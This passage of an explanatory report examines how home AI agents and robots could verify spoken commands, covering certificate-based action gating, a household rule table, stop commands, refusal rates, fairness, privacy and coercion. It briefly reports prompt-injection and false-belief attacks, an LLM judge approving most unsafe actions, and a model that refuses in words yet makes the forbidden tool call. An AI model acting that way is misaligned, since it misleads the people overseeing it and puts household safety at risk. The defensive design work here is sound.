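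### Requiring evidence before an action

The most developed way of putting permission outside the model comes from research on agents that use computers. In *Hallucination as Exploit*, Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) propose "evidence-carrying agents" and test a prototype on web pages, emails and documents. They are concerned with both prompt injection and the model's own mistakes, such as misreading a page and sending a payment to the wrong company.

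In one design, each type of action has a list of facts that must be true. To send an email, for example, the recipient must be trusted, the text must reflect what the user wanted, and any attachment must be allowed. The model can propose the email but can't certify these facts. Separate programs check them and issue certificates, which record what each program found, where and when it found it, the level of confidence, and whether the source is trusted. A fixed rule then compares the certificates with the list and returns "allow", "ask" or "block".

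A fact about where content came from needs at least one trusted certificate and no untrusted ones. The programs examine a web page in different ways, through its code, its visible text and its description for screen readers. As with household sensors, agreement between these programs means little if an attacker controls everything they read.

In a test with 200 tasks, the rule blocked all 140 unsafe actions and allowed all 60 harmless ones. With a test of this size, the rule could still allow as many as 2.7% of unsafe actions. When the system relied on a single type of check, 40% of the attacks based on false beliefs got through. In another 120 tasks in a web browser, the rule allowed no unsafe actions, but the system completed only 85.7% of the harmless ones.

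Zhang and colleagues also tried having a language model judge each action. GPT-5.4 approved 99.25% of the unsafe actions, and the best of five versions, which reasoned over several turns, still approved 79%. Telling the model to be careful helps somewhat more, but, as already seen in robots, a model may not follow the instructions in its prompt.

The researchers divide the remaining risk into three parts:

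risk ≤ missing requirements + faults in the software + false certificates

The first part is harder than it looks. When GPT-5.4 listed the required facts for 12 unfamiliar tools, it included only 46% of the facts that experts had listed. Repairs and a final expert review brought this to 100% and took less than a minute of an expert's time per tool. A family couldn't be expected to do that work, so the maker of the lock or robot would have to.

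The prototype trusts the user's instruction, information from the browser and operating system about where content came from, and lists of approved sites or contacts that the page can't alter. Zhang and colleagues did not test embodied agents, which would have trouble relying on the user's instruction in this way. A person typing into a computer has usually established that the instruction is theirs, but a home agent can't assume that speech in a living room came from the user. It would have to verify who is speaking before treating the words as a user instruction.

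### An illustrative household design

The following design assembles these parts. It is an illustration, and nobody has built or tested it as a whole.

1. Before transcription, the sensors' software creates a provenance label. It records the likely speaker, whether the speaker is live, whom they are addressing, which checks ran and when.
2. The language model reads the transcript and proposes an action, such as unlocking the front door.
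3. A separate program receives the proposed action from the model and the label directly from the sensors' software, so the model can't alter the label.
4. The program looks up the family's rule for that action and returns "allow", "ask" or "refuse".
5. If the answer is "ask", the program requests confirmation through a button, a phone or a PIN.
6. After the action, the program reads the device's state and reports the result to the user.

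The third step applies the rule to the action itself, not to what the model says about it. Wang and colleagues cite tests in which a model refused a harmful request in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. The last step reflects Xu and colleagues' distinction between carrying out an action and confirming that it had the intended effect, which matters because a lock, for example, can receive the right instruction and still jam.

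A family might set its rules like this:

| Action | Who may order it | Evidence required | If evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop moving | Anyone | Anything that sounds like "stop" | Stop anyway |
| Play music, switch on a lamp | Anyone, including guests | Addressed to the assistant | Usually act |
| Turn on the oven | Adults in the family | Live, recognised and addressed to the assistant | Ask |
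| Unlock a door, turn off an alarm | Named adults | The same, from at least two independent sensors | Ask on a second device |

Clear evidence that a voice came from a loudspeaker leads to a refusal in every row except the first. This follows the rule that contradictory evidence should block an action, while incomplete evidence may justify a question. Refusing also avoids sending a message to the owner's phone every time a television character mentions a door.

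The rules depend on an action's details as well as its name. Playing a song from the family's subscription at normal volume is harmless, but buying an album or playing the song at full volume at 3 a.m. is not, so those actions would need their own rows.

If the internet connection fails, the home may have to rely on a simpler program. Wang and colleagues argue that such a fallback may do less than the full system, but must not give anyone more authority, lose track of sources or skip a confirmation. Under this rule, the assistant could still play music stored at home but would not open the door based on a voice match alone.

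### "Play music"

A guest asks the assistant to play music. The voice matches nobody in the family and the guest is outside the camera's view, so the label records an unknown speaker and no face. The program allows the action because the audio shows no sign of a loudspeaker and the words sound like a request to the device.

The assistant will sometimes mistake a character on television for a guest and play unwanted music, which anyone in the room can switch off. Over a year, asking for confirmation would inconvenience the family more than the occasional unexpected song.

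### "Unlock the door"

When a television character asks for the front door to be opened, the microphones trace the voice to the direction of the screen and the camera shows that the owner's lips are still. The program then rejects the request, regardless of how the language model interpreted it.

Later, the owner asks for the same thing from the sofa, in view of the camera. The owner's lip movements match the sound, a depth camera shows a three-dimensional face, and the voice and face both belong to an adult on the list. The program waits until the sentence is complete, then opens the door without asking anything further. If the six-year-old asks, the request may pass every check on its source, but the program refuses because the child isn't on the list.

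Some cases fall between these and are doubtful. Suppose the owner has a cold, so the lip and gaze checks pass but the voice check fails. With the three independent checks described earlier, the odds that the command is genuine are about 31 to 1. This family wants 1,000 to 1 for the door, so the program sends a message to the owner's phone.

How much the owner's answer adds depends on how carefully they read the message. If the owner approves 99% of genuine requests and mistakenly approves 1% of spoofs, an approval multiplies the odds by 99, to about 3,100 to 1, and the door opens. If the owner taps "yes" to 10% of spoofs out of habit, the odds reach only about 310 to 1. The message should therefore name the door and the time of the request, and a stray touch should not be enough to approve it. These figures assume that the owner's mistakes are unrelated to the sensors' mistakes.

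An approval should apply to one request and expire quickly, perhaps after 30 seconds. Otherwise a "yes" meant for the back door might open the front door, or a forgotten message might open it an hour later. The approval should also go straight to the program that applies the rules. If it passed through the language model as text, a sign or a voice could imitate it.

The second device provides evidence that the television can't. A spoken "yes" would come through the same microphone as the doubtful command, and characters on television often say "yes". A button inside the hall is quick and works without a phone, but it shows only that somebody pressed it, so a child could approve the request. A PIN typed on a keypad shows that the person knows a secret. A fixed PIN spoken aloud is weaker because a visitor can overhear it and a recording can replay it. A one-time code on the owner's phone, like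 the delivery robot's, avoids the replay problem.

Homebot has some of what it would need to confirm requests by phone message, because it already accepts messages from a phone and includes a tool for sending them. But its designers don't describe such confirmation, and the chat account would need its own protection.

### "Stop"

If someone shouts "stop" while a household robot is carrying a tray, the robot should stop at once, without requiring a wake word or checking who shouted. The person may be a guest, a child, or an owner whose frightened voice doesn't resemble the enrolled samples.

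The reasoning is the same as for the door, except that ignoring a genuine command is now worse than obeying a false one. If ignoring a genuine "stop" is 1,000 times as bad as pausing for no reason, the robot should stop whenever the odds that the command is genuine are better than 1 to 1,000. If the command fails two of the three earlier checks and the third is unavailable, the odds are still about 1 to 90, so the robot should stop. If it required all three checks to pass, it would ignore 8.7% of genuine shouts.

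The stop command should also bypass the language model. In BT6's tests on a robot dog, earlier input could make the robot ignore or reinterpret later commands, and a model that has been misled about its task may also be wrong about whether to stop. A simple detector for a few words can run on the robot and act directly on its motors. A physical button lets people stop the robot when the room is too loud or they can't speak.

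A robot told to stop has to reach a safe state, which doesn't always mean freezing. A robot helping someone out of a chair shouldn't let go, and one holding a pan of hot water may need to lower it first. These cases resemble the car on the motorway, but they call for a controlled stop rather than a refusal.

The easy route for "stop" commands should cover only the robot's own movement. "Stop the alarm" belongs in the last row of the table because it removes a protection. "Stop and unlock the door" should halt the robot and send the unlock request through the usual checks.

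Sound from a television will sometimes stop the robot as well. The design can limit the disruption by treating resumption as a new action with its own level of risk. A robot that was carrying laundry could wait a few seconds, check that its path is clear and ask whether to continue, and anyone in the room could say yes. A robot that was using a knife should wait for a recognised adult to approve. If an action film keeps interrupting the laundry, the robot can put the basket down and message the owner. It shouldn't ignore shouts from the direction of the television, because they may come from a child standing in front of the screen.

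## Refused commands, privacy and users the checks fail

A home agent that requires all three checks in the earlier example to pass refuses 8.7% of genuine commands. A family that gives 20 commands a day would be refused about 12 times a week. Refusals are unevenly distributed because some families talk to the agent much more than others and some people's voices fail the checks far more often.

### The daily burden

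Twenty commands a day is realistic for a busy smart speaker. Tawfiq Ammari of the University of Michigan and his colleagues collected logs of about 259,000 commands that 170 owners gave between 2015 and 2017. According to a summary by Mozilla, whose researchers took part, people gave Alexa an average of 18.2 commands on the days they used it. Google Home users averaged 23.2, but their median was 10. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) describes a trial that placed 15 smart speakers with older adults for four weeks each and recorded 2,552 exchanges, or about six per speaker a day.

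These counts may be low for current assistants. Amazon (2026) says people interact more than twice as much with Alexa+, which runs on language models, but gives no daily figure.

| User | Commands a day | Refusals at 8.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults in the trial | 6 | One every two days |
| Median Google Home user | 10 | Just under one a day |
| Average Alexa user | 18.2 | 1.6 a day |
| Average Google Home user | 23.2 | 2.0 a day |
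| Twice the Alexa average | 36.4 | 3.2 a day |

Most of these commands don't need three checks. About 17% of the Alexa commands in Ammari's logs controlled smart devices, and most of those were for lights. If only device commands had to pass all three checks, the average Alexa user would get about two refusals a week. A family that applied the rule only to the front door, and unlocked it by voice twice a day, would get a refusal about every six days. With confirmation on a second device, they would get a message to answer instead of a refusal.

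Refusals also add to the mistakes assistants already make. In the same logs, 17% of Google Home entries and 11% of Alexa entries were queries the device hadn't understood or conversations it had misheard. Unless the agent explains why it did nothing, the owner can't tell a refusal from a misunderstanding and won't know whether to speak more clearly or move into the camera's view.

There is little evidence on how people respond to intent checks. One of Ammari's interviewees was frustrated that his kitchen speaker wouldn't turn off the light until he named the room. Edu and colleagues cite users who switch off their assistants between uses because they don't trust the privacy controls. Neither finding shows how many refusals or confirmation messages a family would tolerate before disabling the checks.

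A user whose voice a check handles badly is likely to be refused again for the same reason when repeating a command. If refusals were random, repeating the command would nearly always work, and fewer than 1% of commands would fail twice.

### Speech impairments

Dysarthria, which can result from cerebral palsy or Parkinson's disease, makes speech less clear and often slower or quieter. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Voice Wake-Up for Dysarthria*, trained a wake-word detector on Mandarin speakers without the condition. The detector missed none of the wake words from speakers without dysarthria but 37.1% of those from speakers with it. At that rate, someone with dysarthria who gave 20 commands a day would have more than seven fail before verification began.

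Further training on other dysarthric speakers cut the misses to 18.8%, and three minutes of speech from each user cut them to 8.3%. The test included only six people with dysarthria and two without. The person who was hardest to understand still got poor results.

A larger model can do better. The system in Liu, Kong and colleagues' *Optimizing Dysarthria Wake-Up Word Spotting* (2024) won a competition by missing 0.5% of dysarthric wake words, again using speech from each user. Its main network has about 300 million parameters, roughly 2,000 times as many as a detector designed to run on a phone. The team set the detection threshold by ranking all the test recordings, which a smart speaker can't do because it receives commands one at a time.

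Checks for synthetic speech may also be less accurate for people who stutter. *FairSSD* (Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2024) tested six detectors and found an average equal error rate of 5.29% with fluent speech and 36.31% with stuttered speech. Some of this gap may come from the recordings, because the stuttered speech came from podcasts, unlike the speech used to train the detectors. One detector also labelled every fluent speaker in another collection as synthetic. The study didn't test replay detectors such as ArrayID, so it doesn't show how often they would refuse someone who stutters.

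Even an accurate liveness check would refuse every command except "stop" from people who communicate through a speech-generating device, because their voice comes from a loudspeaker. The household design described earlier wouldn't offer them confirmation either. The family could instead pair the device with the agent digitally, as a registered source of commands. Anyone who picked up the device could then give orders as its owner, so unlocking the front door would still require a PIN or another form of proof.

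Confirmation by phone may not help either. Cerebral palsy and Parkinson's disease can affect the hands as well as speech, so an owner whose spoken command fails may also struggle to tap "yes" within 30 seconds. A large switch on a wheelchair or a longer time limit would make confirming easier, but either would also give someone else more opportunity to approve the request.

### Age and accent

Differences among adults can be small. López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me*, tested a Spanish wake-word detector and reported F1 scores of 98.6% for men and 98.3% for women. Scores ranged from 98.3 to 99.6% across age groups and from 97.8 to 98.7% across accents. The test had only 47 speakers, none under 21 and one over 50.

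Synthetic-speech detectors varied more. At one threshold, one of the six that Yadav's team tested wrongly flagged South Asian women's English as synthetic at a rate 52 percentage points higher than Canadian women's.

Speech recognition is often less accurate for older adults, and cognitive impairment can reduce accuracy further. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites a study in which older adults read assistant commands aloud. The software got 22% of words wrong for those with normal cognition and 27% for those with mild impairment. A wrong word can make a genuine request look like a remark to somebody else.

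The largest measured gap is between adults and young children. In *An Age-Agnostic System for Robust Speaker Verification*, Zheng, Shetty and colleagues (2025) tested voice recognition trained on adults. Its equal error rate was 0.8% for adults, 6.15% for tenth-graders and 30.65% for kindergartners. The researchers then combined an adult model with a child model, weighting each by how likely the speaker was to be an adult or a child. This cut the rate for kindergartners to 8.9% but raised the adult rate to 1.89%. A family's children would find the combined system more convenient, but its adults' commands would be somewhat less secure.

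A child's enrolled voice recording also becomes less reliable as the child grows. Shetty, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used yearly recordings of eight children from first to fourth grade in *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification*. Their best system averaged an equal error rate of about 25% when the recordings were a year apart and 32.6% when they were three years apart. Enrolling a child again each school year would help, though error rates within a single year were still 8 to 20%.

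For many commands this doesn't matter, because turning on a lamp doesn't require a voice match and a six-year-old shouldn't be able to unlock the door anyway. It matters more for a ten-year-old who comes home alone. A keypad code would let the child in without a voice check, but the child might share it with friends.

### Eye contact, guests and calls from elsewhere

Google's Look and Talk requires the user to keep looking at the camera while speaking. That could exclude blind people, some autistic people and anyone who can't hold their head steady, but Google hasn't published refusal rates for these groups. They can use the wake word instead, which skips the gaze check. For a sensitive command, a button could replace gaze as evidence that the user means to address the device, although it wouldn't show who had pressed it.

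Guests can't use Look and Talk unless they enrol, and the feature is off in Guest Mode. Guests can still use the wake word for music and lights. If a babysitter needs to open the door, the owner could give the babysitter a code that works only that evening. This is more secure than enrolling the babysitter's voice and forgetting to remove it, but anyone who learns the code can use it until it expires.

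An owner calling from another room may be out of the camera's view and beyond Speaker-Sonar's reliable range of 2 metres. If an owner phones home and shouts a command through a relative's speakerphone, the agent should refuse it because the voice comes from a loudspeaker. In both cases the owner can use an app on a locked phone instead. The door's security then depends on the phone and on who else knows its passcode.

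### What the sensors reveal

Each sensor that helps verify a command also collects information about people who aren't giving one.

| Sensor | What it can reveal about the household | What it can reveal about visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | Conversations, who is speaking and their mood | Their words and voice |
| Camera | Faces, activities and who spends time together | Their faces and when they came |
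| Ultrasound or radar | Whether a room is occupied and, with some radar, breathing and heartbeat | That somebody is there |
| Wearable | When the wearer speaks, moves or takes it off | Nearby speech, if it has a microphone |
| Device records | Requests, purchases and daily routine | Anything they ask for |

A visitor who declines to enrol still has their voice measured, because the software has to compare it with the stored samples to find out that it belongs to nobody in the family. The software can delete the visitor's measurements immediately, but the visitor has to trust that it does.

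Ultrasound records no faces or words, but it can detect when a room is occupied, and several weeks of that data could show when people sleep, work and go away. Amazon's *What Is Presence Detection?* explains that some Echo devices can detect a person sitting still and reading, and that features using this ability may be on by default.

Histories reveal even more. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reports that Alexa's newer shopping tools depend heavily on Amazon keeping records of a customer's purchases and conversations across devices. Customers can review their interactions in a privacy dashboard, but few may do so. In Ammari's survey, about 70% knew that their assistant kept a history, but only about 11% had ever viewed or deleted entries.

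### What on-device processing leaves unsolved

Processing sensor data inside the home reduces what a provider receives, but the provider can still learn what the device inferred from that data. Look and Talk analyses its video on the display, which then sends the user's request to Google once it activates. Amazon's presence detection keeps the ultrasound recording on the Echo, but the Echo sends a notification to Amazon's cloud when it detects someone.

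Even with local processing, a resident who controls the device may be able to see camera pictures or logs of other people in the home, and a thief or hacker may get them too. Local processing also doesn't make the checks fairer, and small local models may do worse with unusual voices.

Processing audio only on the device also weakens security. Amazon's method for detecting an unplanned broadcast compares requests from many homes, which a device working alone can't do. The device could send a short acoustic fingerprint instead of the recording, but the provider would still be able to identify which programme the family was watching. Immediately deleting recordings protects privacy but leaves an owner with less evidence if the door opens by mistake.

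### Biometric rules

European and American laws limit voice and face recognition. Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to process biometric data to identify a person only on specific grounds, such as explicit consent. The regulation exempts purely household activity, but under recital 18 it still applies to companies that provide the means for processing personal data in that activity. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a private company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry.

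A 2025 amendment extended American rules on children's online privacy to voiceprints and facial templates, with a general compliance deadline of April 22, 2026. Operators usually need a parent's consent if their service is aimed at children under 13 or if they know they are collecting data from a child under 13.

Visiting adults are the hardest case, because the owner can't consent for them. Processing under the GDPR includes any operation on personal data, however brief, so deleting a guest's voiceprint after a second may not remove the need for consent. A manufacturer could offer a guest mode that turns off face and voice recognition and allows only low-risk commands. The agent would then have less evidence for telling a guest from a television character, so television dialogue would start unwanted music more often.

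### When a resident is the threat

If somebody forces the owner to tell the agent to unlock the front door, every check passes, because the owner is live, recognised, permitted and plainly addressing the agent.

Fear may change the owner's voice enough to cause a refusal, but this isn't a dependable defence. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compared neutral enrolment recordings with later speech across 12 voice recognition models. The average equal error rate was 8.3% when the later speech was neutral and 25.6% when it was fearful. The same effect could stop a frightened owner from getting help, so emergency calls shouldn't depend on a voice match.

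Some alarm systems accept a duress code, which appears to work normally but alerts someone outside. A home agent could do the same with a second PIN. The owner would have to remember it under pressure, and an attacker who knew about the feature might demand the other code. A delay before risky actions would give the owner time to cancel them, but it would also slow genuine requests for those actions.

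Verification can also help one resident control others. Whoever manages the account may be able to remove a partner from the list of people who can open the door, check when the partner came home or read the partner's requests. Better sensors would enforce those rules more reliably and produce a more detailed record. Ammari's study found disputes over relatives who became "secondary users" by being in the room, but it didn't measure coercion. The prototypes were tested against loudspeakers, impostors and altered inputs, so their error rates don't measure this risk either.

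The most important protection is that a door should always open by hand from the inside, whatever the agent decides, even though this also lets a small child out. Each adult should be able to see who has access, delete their own voice and face data, and be told when the rules change. The system could also require two adults to agree before it removes one of them, but this would make it harder to shut out a dangerous partner quickly. The person at risk may then need the manufacturer to separate the accounts without asking the other adult.

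Camera shutters and optional wearables give every resident some control over monitoring, but more spoofs get through when a check is missing. The family can make up for this by requiring a button or PIN for the door while the camera is covered. If the owner covers the camera for a visitor who dislikes it, entering the PIN would take a few seconds.
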